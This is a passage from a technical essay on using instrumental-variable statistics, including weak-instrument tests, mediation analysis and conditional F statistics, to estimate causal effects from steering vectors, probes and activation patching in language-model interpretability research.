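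Moreira's conditional likelihood ratio test largely avoids this. When the variances of the estimates are known, its statistic is

LR(β₀) = AR(β₀) − (the smallest AR at any β)

where AR is the Anderson–Rubin statistic. This measures how much worse β₀ fits than the best-fitting value, so general disagreement between the vectors counts for much less. The difficulty is that the statistic's distribution depends on the unknown strength of the vectors. Moreira's solution has three steps:

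1. Remove from the estimated first stages the part that is correlated with the errors in ρ̂ⱼ − β₀π̂ⱼ.
2. Hold the remainder fixed. It still contains information about the vectors' strength, but is independent of those errors.
3. Simulate the errors many times, compute the statistic each time and use its 95th percentile as the cut-off.

For ten vectors, the cut-off falls from 18.3 when the remainder is zero towards 3.84 as the remainder grows. With one vector, the test is the same as the Anderson–Rubin test. Andrews and colleagues recommend the conditional test when there is one treatment and the observations are independent with equal error variances, but say that economists have not agreed on a method for other cases. *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (2020) adds that the conditional test requires a linear first stage, while the Anderson–Rubin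 test does not. Linearity is doubtful for steering if the researcher treats one vector at several strengths as several instruments, because a probe's probability cannot rise above 1.

If the concept's effect varies between sentences, valid vectors may have different ratios, which is a more serious problem. Vestre (2026), in *Inference on the TSLS Estimand with Weak Instruments and Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, proves that both tests can then reject the true value of the two-stage least squares average too often, with the rejection rate approaching 100 percent as the instruments become stronger. Vestre proposes a replacement that tests only the weighted average and doesn't require the vectors to have the same ratio. However, the theory excludes instruments that are weak because compliers and defiers cancel out, which is a likely reason for a steering vector to be weak. With a single vector,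 varying effects change the meaning of the ratio but do not invalidate the Anderson–Rubin set.

### Hundreds of features or heads

A researcher might try to strengthen her experiment by intervening on hundreds of attention heads or internal features, each as a separate instrument. If she tests every head on equally many sentences, two-stage least squares gives

β̂ = (sum of π̂ⱼρ̂ⱼ)/(sum of π̂ⱼ²)

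Squaring an estimate adds its noise to the total. Suppose there are 200 heads, each with a true π of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.05 (invented numbers). On average, the denominator is

200 × (0.01² + 0.05²) = 0.02 + 0.50

so about 96 percent of it is noise. The estimate mostly reflects how chance errors in π̂ and ρ̂ vary together, which is the confounded relationship she was trying to avoid. Adding more heads of the same kind does not help, because the signal and the noise grow at the same rate.

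Splitting the sentences does help, because if she estimates each π once from each half, the product of the two estimates averages 0.01², with no added noise term. Jackknife methods apply the same idea more efficiently by leaving out the products of each observation with itself. *Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (2020) develops a jackknife version of the Anderson–Rubin test that remains valid with many weak instruments and unequal error variances. It also provides a preliminary test for choosing between this method and a more conventional one.

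### Screening on F

The common practice of discarding experiments with a first-stage F below 10 and reporting the usual interval for the rest can make the weak-instrument problem worse, because an experiment with a weak instrument passes only if chance makes the instrument look strong.

Suppose the true values are β = 3 and π = 0.10, with the same standard errors as before, 0.06 for Y and 0.05 for D. About 12 percent of such experiments have an F above 10, which requires π̂ to be at least 0.158. In these experiments ρ̂ still averages 0.30, so the estimate ρ̂/π̂ is typically below 1.9. The usual 95 percent interval contains the true effect in about 90 percent of all experiments, but in only about 35 percent of those with an F above 10. Even the Anderson–Rubin set contains it in only about 80 percent of the latter.

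Andrews and colleagues found a similar distortion in simulations based on published economics papers. The highest false rejection rate for a nominal 5 percent test was below 35 percent when they kept every simulated sample, but above 70 percent when they dropped those with an F below 10. Changing the threshold only shifts the distortion to instruments near the new threshold.

Screening only on the sign of the first-stage estimate is much safer. Angrist and Kolesár prove that, when theory correctly predicts the sign of π, keeping only estimates with that sign roughly halves the median bias. This screening also barely changes how often the usual interval contains the true effect. Any stricter cut-off on the first-stage t statistic gives a larger bias. Sign screening could be useful for a steering vector whose direction of effect is well established, but not if the researcher chooses the expected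 sign after seeing the probe's readings.

Interpretability researchers also screen when they try many layers and strengths and report the combination that moved the probe most. This selection does not distort the interval if they choose the layer and strength on one set of sentences, estimate π and ρ on another, and report the second result whatever its F.

### How interpretability researchers measure uncertainty

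Interpretability papers often report a point estimate without a confidence interval. Three recent papers address this, but none covers the ratio of an intervention's effect on behaviour to its effect on a concept.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the search for circuits, small sets of connections that are supposed to account for a behaviour. They measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the mean. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

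They then repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, for three models and three tasks, including subject–verb agreement. To measure the overlap between two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them, so identical circuits score 1. The average overlap was 0.561 across bootstrap samples, 0.790 when they generated new datasets, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. Changing the method could alter the circuits even more. In one Llama model, some settings produced circuits that shared less than a tenth of their connections with the median circuit.

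An average can be precise even when prompts vary widely. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 400 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 5 percent of the mean. Much of the instability probably comes from the next step, where the search keeps some connections and drops others, so small errors change which ones it keeps. Surprisingly, resampled data gave less stable circuits than new data. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 percent of the original prompts, with repeats filling the remaining places.

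Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This would improve reporting on circuits, but bootstrapping a Wald ratio would still give misleading intervals when the vector is weak.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) addresses a different kind of error. Interpretability methods can find plausible structure in networks with random weights. The title compares this to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The researchers tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

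Their remedy is to run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network)/(B + 1)

They tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 randomised copies of the network for each. Probes could predict the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. In the third task, probes predicted the locations of places from a Pythia model's activations, and the final layers clearly beat the randomised copies.

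With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one random network matches the real one, the result is not significant at the 5 percent level, so the negative findings are fairly weak evidence. The method would still suit the placebo first stage, where the researcher could use, say, 199 randomised networks instead of one and count how many give a π at least as large as the real network's. A small p would show that the first stage depends on what the network learned, but not that the probe measures the intended concept. The paper describes passing such a test as a very low bar.

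An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so it isn't valid when researchers check their results as they come in and stop when they like what they see. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every run. There is at least a 95 percent chance that all of these intervals contain the true average.

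In one version, a separate imaginary gambler bets against each possible average m, starting with 1 unit and placing a bet before each new result. If m is correct, its gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval contains every m whose gambler has not reached 20 units. The Anderson–Rubin set is also built by testing every candidate value and keeping those the test does not reject.

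Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task of working out which of two people receives something. The score for each prompt was

(patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference, and Asiaee set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. Average scores were between 0.959 and 0.972. For the 13-head circuit, the betting method needed 102 prompts to establish that the average was at least 0.90, while a simpler method needed 1,875.

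A second experiment tested whether simplified versions of a small image classifier still gave the same answers as the original when internal values were swapped between images. When each value had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, several versions could be certified as agreeing with the original at least 90 percent of the time. When the chance was 50 percent, none could be certified at that level, and the best agreed only 69 percent of the time.

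The patching score also has a denominator that can be close to zero. Restricting the score to between 0 and 1 keeps the average stable but can hide the problem. Suppose the clean and corrupted logit differences are almost equal on every prompt, and patching randomly raises or lowers the output by a much larger amount. About half the restricted scores would be 1 and half would be 0, so a confidence sequence would give a narrow interval around 0.5 even though the patch has no effect on average. This example is invented and extreme, and such noise would not produce recovery near 0.97, but papers should report how often the denominator is small and how many scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1 before they were restricted.

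Confidence sequences could also be combined with the Anderson–Rubin test. For each candidate value β₀, the researcher would compute a confidence sequence for the mean of ΔY − β₀ΔD, where ΔY and ΔD are the changes in Y and D, and discard β₀ if the sequence ever excluded zero. The set of remaining values would be valid whenever she stopped sampling, provided that she could bound the changes in advance. This combination follows from the two methods, but no published study seems to have tried it.

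### Errors outside the interval

None of these intervals allows for off-target effects unless the researcher repeats the test for every plausible value of δ. In the worked example, letting δ range from −0.05 to 0.05 widens the interval from 1.3–150 to about 1.0–175.

The interval also doesn't account for the choice of prompts. A standard error describes how much the result would vary across new samples from the same source. If every sentence comes from a few templates with short, regular nouns, a narrow interval is not evidence about long sentences or irregular plurals. The image classifier shows that the choice of intervention matters in the same way. Asiaee therefore asks researchers to state which inputs and interventions their average covers, and acknowledges that a precise estimate does not show that the chosen measure captures the mechanism of interest.

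Errors in the probe can be even more misleading. The Anderson–Rubin set widens to reflect random noise in the probe's readings, but not to reflect systematic error. If the probe registers only half of the true change in the concept, π̂ is half its correct value and the estimated effect is twice its correct value, however many sentences she runs.

A bad measurement can make the interval narrower. If she uses a linear probe that reads the same layer where she adds the vector, s_D is zero and F is infinite. With the other numbers unchanged, the Anderson–Rubin set shrinks to 1.8–4.2, even though the later layers might not use the change at all.

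## What an instrument can and cannot show about mediation

Even a valid confidence interval for β leaves open how much of an intervention's effect passes through the concept. If everything is linear, the total effect of adding the "plural" vector is

ρ = δ + πβ

where πβ is the part that the concept mediates and δ is the part that bypasses it. The exclusion restriction sets δ to zero, so a researcher who relies on it has already assumed that the concept mediates the whole effect. If she multiplies the Wald ratio by the first stage to find the mediated part, she gets π × ρ/π = ρ, or 100 percent, whatever her data look like.

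Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) object to this use of instruments in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* because researchers often want to know whether a direct effect exists. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) adds that direct effects are not typically zero.

Imai and colleagues discuss a 1997 experiment in which 136 students watched a local newscast whose final story presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a free speech issue or as a threat to public order. The public-order version raised the importance that students gave to public order by 0.674 points and lowered their tolerance of the Klan's speeches by 0.540. The experimenters suspected that the newscast also affected tolerance through attitudes to free speech, so the exclusion restriction was implausible. Using the newscast as an instrument for concern about public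 order would still attribute the whole fall in tolerance to that concern, giving a ratio of −0.80. Imai and colleagues do not make this calculation, and its first-stage F is only about 4.9.

A direct effect can also hide mediation completely. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolling towards a hiker causes the hiker to duck, which saves the hiker's life. But the hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so the boulder's total effect on survival is zero. The Wald ratio is therefore zero too, even though ducking saved the hiker.

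Economists who want to measure the mediated part can look for a second instrument that moves the mediator. *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (2022) shows that this recovers both the direct and the indirect effect if effects are the same for everyone. In the running example, the vector raises the probe's reading by 0.5 and the logit difference by 2. Suppose a second, cleaner edit raises them by 0.2 and 0.6. Then β is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, the concept mediates 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 of the first vector's effect, and the direct effect δ is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The researcher now needs exclusion to hold for the second edit instead of the first vector.

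*Testing Identification in Mediation and Dynamic Treatment Models* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2024) proposes a check for such a design. Among cases with the same treatment, mediator and control variables, a valid instrument for the mediator should not predict the outcome, provided that nothing else confounds the mediator. This check would probably be too strict for steering, because probe readings and verb scores have common causes, such as the plural noun "keys". It could therefore fail even if the second edit were a valid instrument.

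### Holding the mediator at its original value

In a network, the researcher can test for a direct effect by experiment, as Vig and colleagues did for single neurons. She runs the sentence with steering but overwrites the mediator with its value from the unsteered run. Any remaining change in the output must have bypassed the mediator. If steering normally raises the logit difference by 2, but by only 0.5 with the mediator held fixed, three quarters of the effect depends on the mediator's change.

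The remaining 0.5 is the natural direct effect, called "natural" because each sentence keeps the mediator value it had without steering. If she instead set the mediator to the same constant in every sentence, she would measure what Huber and colleagues call the controlled direct effect.

A researcher can do this experiment on a network with only one more run per sentence. Nobody can do it on people, because it would require a student who watched the public-order newscast but kept the attitude she would have had after the free-speech one. Imai and colleagues therefore assume that, among similar students who saw the same newscast, attitudes vary as if at random. They point out that even a randomised experiment cannot test this assumption directly.

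The experiment works well if the mediator is an activation, such as the output of one attention head. To hold a concept fixed, she has to know which part of the activation encodes it. Suppose her probe is linear, with a direction w of length 1, and its reading before steering was r₀. She can restore that reading by replacing the steered activation h with

h + (r₀ − w·h)w

Resetting the activation along w holds the probe's reading fixed, but it may not hold the concept fixed. If the model also encodes number in other directions, or later retrieves it from another token's activation, some of the concept's effect will remain and be counted as a direct effect. If w also encodes sentence length, the reset will block part of an off-target effect, and the estimated mediated share will be too large.

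Imai and colleagues' definitions also require that the outcome depend on the mediator's value, not on how the mediator got it. A complete activation meets this condition because later layers receive the same numbers however the researcher produced them. A probe reading may not meet it, because many different activations give the same reading of "plural" and can lead the model to produce different verbs.

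The held state may also be one the model never reaches. Researchers sometimes replace an activation with its average over many inputs. Mueller describes a pair of neurons whose activations always lie on a circle and whose average is the centre, which no input produces. Using each sentence's own recorded value avoids this problem, but the combination of an unsteered mediator and steered surroundings may still be unlike any state that ordinary text produces.

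### Interactions between the paths

The equation ρ = δ + πβ treats the two paths as separate. If the effect of the concept depends on whether steering is on, she needs a fourth run, in which steering is off but the concept has the value that steering would give it. Here is an invented example:

| Steering | Concept's value | Rise in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| off | unsteered | 0 |
| on | unsteered | 0.5 |
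| off | steered | 0.5 |
| on | steered | 2 |

Changing the concept adds 1.5 when steering is on and only 0.5 when it is off. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the 1.5 the natural indirect effect and the 0.5 the pure indirect effect. (Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity they call pure.) The difference is the interaction:

interaction = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 1

The total effect is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the pure direct effect, and the interaction. Since steering raises the probe's reading by 0.5, the effect of a full unit of "plural" is 4 by the Wald ratio, 3 by the hold-fixed experiment, and 1 if she changes the concept without steering. The estimate of 3 is correct for the steered model and 1 is correct for the unsteered model, but she needs the fourth run to get the latter.

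Ordinary activation patching has the same ambiguity. The "clean" prompt produces the behaviour, and the "corrupted" prompt is the comparison. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run measures the pure indirect effect, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run measures the natural indirect effect, which includes the interaction between the component and the paths that bypass it.

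Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by both measures. For GPT-2 small, the rank correlations were:

| Task and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed | 0.996 |
| Which of two people receives something, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a range with a later year | 0.513 |
| Which of two people receives something, no repeated name | 0.509 |

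In larger models, the correlations for the last two tasks fell as low as 0.10 and 0.15.

They also proved a bound that explains this pattern. The interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the output curves between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the output responds linearly. Replacing "boy" with "boys" moves everything only a little, so its interactions should be small. Assuming the same for steering would be risky, because some effective vectors are dozens of times larger than the natural change.

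Researchers often test interpretability methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. These transformers keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 compiled programs. A method that ignores interactions could do well on these benchmarks and still give misleading results on a trained model.

### Components that compensate for an edit

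An interaction can be negative because one component takes over when another stops working. When *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed one layer of attention heads from a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head's output directly raises the logit of the correct next token with how far that logit falls when they replace the output with the head's output on unrelated text. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed such compensation, but the amount varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

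Some of the compensation needs no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything else counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

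If the original logit is 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 (invented numbers), removing a contribution of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.51, but rescaling the original logit raises it by 0.30, so the net drop is 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 percent of the compensation. The rescaling remains even if a researcher freezes every later head and MLP.

The same formula implies that steering has an off-target effect, which is derived here and not reported in their paper. A large vector lengthens the residual stream, which shrinks the existing logits. In the running example, the logit difference starts at −3. If steering shrinks its magnitude by 10 percent, the difference rises to −2.7 even if the vector has nothing to do with number. Any vector that lengthens the residual stream by the same amount will have the same effect, so a control with random vectors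 should detect it.

Compensation also complicates the hold-fixed experiment. If she resets the concept to "singular" in one layer, later layers may restore "plural" from other information, and she would count the result as a direct effect. Holding the probe's reading fixed in every later layer would help, but each additional edit makes the model's state less natural.

In GPT-2 small, interactions can almost cancel an important component's effect. In the task with two people, "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. One of these heads has a pure indirect effect of 2.575, the largest of any head, and an interaction of −2.281. Its natural indirect effect is the sum of the two, 0.294, which ranks twelfth.

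Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task with their values from corrupted prompts, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the same way lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

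Mueller warns that researchers who edit one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes, such as two heads that can each produce the behaviour alone. He acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated such simultaneous redundancy in large language models, where several causes often add up. Backup components are better documented. A null result from removing one component is therefore weak evidence that it has no role. Mueller recommends both removing a component where it is active and activating it where it is not.

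### Two different denominators

The normalised patching score that Asiaee averaged, (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted), also appears in Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 in the patched run, the score is 2/4 = 0.5, so the patch restored half the gap.

The patching score resembles a Wald ratio but has a different denominator. The Wald ratio divides by the change in the treatment, here the concept, which gives an effect per unit of the concept. The patching score divides by the change in the outcome when the whole prompt changes, which gives a share of the prompt's total effect. The score doesn't use any measurement of the concept, so a high score provides no information about the first stage.

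Both ratios are unstable when the denominator is small, but the remedies differ. A small first stage means the intervention hardly moved the concept, so the researcher needs a better vector or more sentences. A small gap between the clean and corrupted runs means the two prompts produce nearly the same behaviour on the measure she wants to explain, so she needs different prompts. In either case, she can use a Fieller interval if she reports a ratio of averages.

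Interactions also affect the score. The formula's numerator is the effect of copying a clean activation into a corrupted run, which is the pure indirect effect. Patching in the opposite direction would give the natural indirect effect. For the name mover head with effects of 2.575 and 0.294, the two scores would differ by a factor of nearly nine. Restoring one clean activation tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back, so Mechanistic Validity seems wrong to present a score computed this way as evidence that a component is necessary.

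### Several concepts moved together

If the researcher suspects that her vector changes sentence length as well as number, she can measure both and treat length as a second treatment. The effect through length is then no longer off-target. She needs at least two vectors, and each gives one equation:

ρ₁ = π₁₁β₁ + π₁₂β₂

ρ₂ = π₂₁β₁ + π₂₂β₂

where πⱼ₁ and πⱼ₂ are vector j's effects on number and length. The equations have a unique solution only if the two vectors move the concepts in different proportions. This is the rank condition. With more concepts, she needs at least as many vectors as concepts, and no concept's first-stage effects may be a fixed combination of the others'.

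Meeting the condition only barely is almost as bad as failing it. Suppose one vector moves number and length by 0.4 and 0.3, the other moves them by 0.4 and 0.31, and both true effects are 1 (all invented). The reduced forms should be 0.70 and 0.71. If she measures the second as 0.72, subtracting the equations gives

0.01β₂ = 0.02

so β₂ is 2 and β₁ is 0.25. An error of 0.01 has doubled one effect and removed three quarters of the other. An equal error in the opposite direction would give 0 for length and 1.75 for number. She can estimate the combined effect of the two changes accurately, but she can't tell how much comes from each.

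Ordinary first-stage tests do not detect this. Suppose she tests the vectors on separate sentences, and the four first-stage effect estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.01. The F statistics are then 1,600 for number and about 930 for length.

Sanderson and Windmeijer (2016), in *A weak instrument F-test in linear IV models with multiple endogenous variables*, developed a conditional F statistic for this problem. It measures how well the instruments move one treatment after allowing for what they do to the others. For number, she would find the multiple c of the effects on length that best matches the effects on number, subtract it, and test whether anything is left. With k vectors and equal, independent standard errors s, their formula simplifies to

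F = [sum of (π̂ⱼ₁ − cπ̂ⱼ₂)²] / [(k − 1)s²(1 + c²)]

Here c is about 1.31, the differences are about 0.007 and −0.006, and the conditional F is about 0.3. She would need roughly 50 times as many sentences to raise the F to 16.38, the same threshold as for one vector and one concept.

A second vector that moved number by 0.4 without changing length would help far more. The conditional F statistics would be about 576 and 395, and the same error of 0.01 in the second reduced form would give estimates of 1.03 and 0.97.

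Sanderson and Windmeijer found an equally large gap between the two statistics in a simulation with four instruments and 10,000 observations. The ordinary F statistics averaged 1,290 and 2,503, but the conditional ones averaged 4.7. Angrist and Pischke's earlier version of the test used the wrong variance, so its statistics averaged 11.8 and 22.9 on the same data and it often failed to detect the weakness.

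A conditional F-statistic can be much lower than the ordinary one and still be high enough. In a genetic example in *One-Sample Mendelian Randomization and Instrumental Variable Analyses in R and Stata* (2026), the ordinary F-statistics were 630 and 340, and the conditional ones were 63 and 60. Both conditional values were well above the threshold of 19.93 for that design, and the estimates of 0.447 and 0.350 were close to the true values of 0.5 and 0.3.

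With three or more treatments, conditional F statistics can also identify which ones the instruments fail to separate. Sanderson and Windmeijer simulated a case in which the instruments moved two of three treatments in nearly fixed proportions. The conditional F averaged 4.8 for each of those two and 198 for the third, whose estimated effect remained accurate. The Cragg–Donald test, described in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression*, checks the rank condition for all the treatments at once, so it would detect a problem but not identify which treatments were affected.

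Steering vectors may often fail this test because vectors built from the same dataset tend to mix number and length in the same proportions. Ten such vectors could have very large ordinary F statistics and still fail to separate the two concepts. Adding a vector built from sentences matched for length, or a vector for length itself, would let number and length vary separately.

### Exact blindness and weak evidence

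Patching heads one at a time can fail for a similar reason. When one head feeds another linearly, this method completely misses some of the interactions that Kadu and colleagues studied, just as two vectors with identical proportions cannot separate two concepts.

How much patching misses depends on the range of formulas the researcher is willing to consider. A cubic formula for the combined effect of two heads has ten coefficients. Patching the heads one at a time fixes only seven independent combinations of these coefficients, so three of the ten dimensions, or 30 percent, remain untested. With five heads, the untested share is 71.4 percent. Other connections hide fewer interactions. A normalisation step can hide only those of degree five or higher, and a simple attention connection hides no polynomial interactions.

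Trained models don't follow the straight-line relationship exactly. In the 185 runs that Kadu and colleagues examined, from GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-site patching gave at least some evidence of every cubic interaction. That evidence was often weak, which is why joint patching usually made the predicted interaction much easier to see. The results describe only this sample, because the runs shared prompts and tasks, the researchers excluded runs in which the output barely varied, and they looked at the data before settling on the analysis.

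Whether heads actually interact is a separate question. To measure it, Kadu and colleagues set both outputs directly and computed

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Here u and v are replacement outputs for the upstream and downstream heads, and 0 means the original output. T is zero if the downstream head's effect stays the same after the upstream head changes. In the circuit for the task with two people, T was typically 0.00709 logits, which gives the figure of 2.62 percent. T was larger for some states, and in the median run its largest value was 17.4 percent of the usual effect.

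A replication on 24 new prompts met both preregistered criteria for a small interaction. The comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish from numerical noise. Because Kadu and colleagues also forced the downstream head's output, the experiment could not detect the main way the upstream head is supposed to work, which is by changing what the downstream head writes.

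This may explain why the interactions are so much smaller than the −2.281 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for a head in the same circuit. They changed the whole prompt, so every component that bypassed the head could contribute to the interaction. Kadu and colleagues changed two outputs and held one of them fixed. A small interaction in one experiment does not rule out a large one in the other.

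The study also shows how badly estimates can go wrong when evidence is weak. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to the single-site results and used it to predict T. The typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero. The data had sufficient rank for the fit but contained too little information about the interaction. Running the missing combinations was much better than fitting a more elaborate model.

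Designs should be compared over the same range of intervention strengths. Joint patching at first seemed to provide unusually weak evidence about at least one interaction in 105 of the 185 runs, but the single-site experiments had used more extreme strengths. When Kadu and colleagues matched the ranges, the number of such runs fell to 9.

### Different steering vectors with the same output

A researcher may hope to work backwards from the output to the direction that encodes a concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* offers a proof that this is impossible under certain conditions. For a small push, the change in the logits is approximately

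αJv

where J is a matrix of the logits' sensitivities to each number in the activation. If some other direction v₀ has no effect on the logits, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv

Adding any amount of v₀ gives a different vector with the same output, so the output alone cannot determine which vector represents the concept.

The proof assumes that the network is smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that at least some directions affect the output. It also needs J's rank to be lower than the number of activation values, so that a direction such as v₀ exists. This isn't guaranteed, because a language model has many more possible tokens than activation values per layer. J also differs between prompts, so the two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if v₀ has no effect on the output for any of them.

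As evidence of low rank, the paper reports that activations in a Llama model varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. However, pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can still affect the output. The dormant directions in the argument about subspace patching are of this kind. The paper acknowledges that it did not check whether the two sets of directions coincide.

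Its experiments support a weaker conclusion than exact equivalence. The perpendicular additions hardly changed the models' behaviour, but across ten combinations of model and trait they moved the logits 54 to 105 percent as much as steering did. One would not expect changes this large from directions that have no effect on the output, although the paper correctly emphasises that replacing the vector with a random one moved the logits even further.

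The argument still matters for the Wald ratio, because a direction that does not affect the output may affect the probe. Suppose the "plural" vector raises the logit difference by 2 and the probe's reading by 0.5, and adding v₀ raises the reading by another 0.5 without changing the output. The ratio then falls from 4 to 2. The researcher therefore has to show that the model uses the direction the probe reads, for example by changing that direction alone and checking whether the verb changes.
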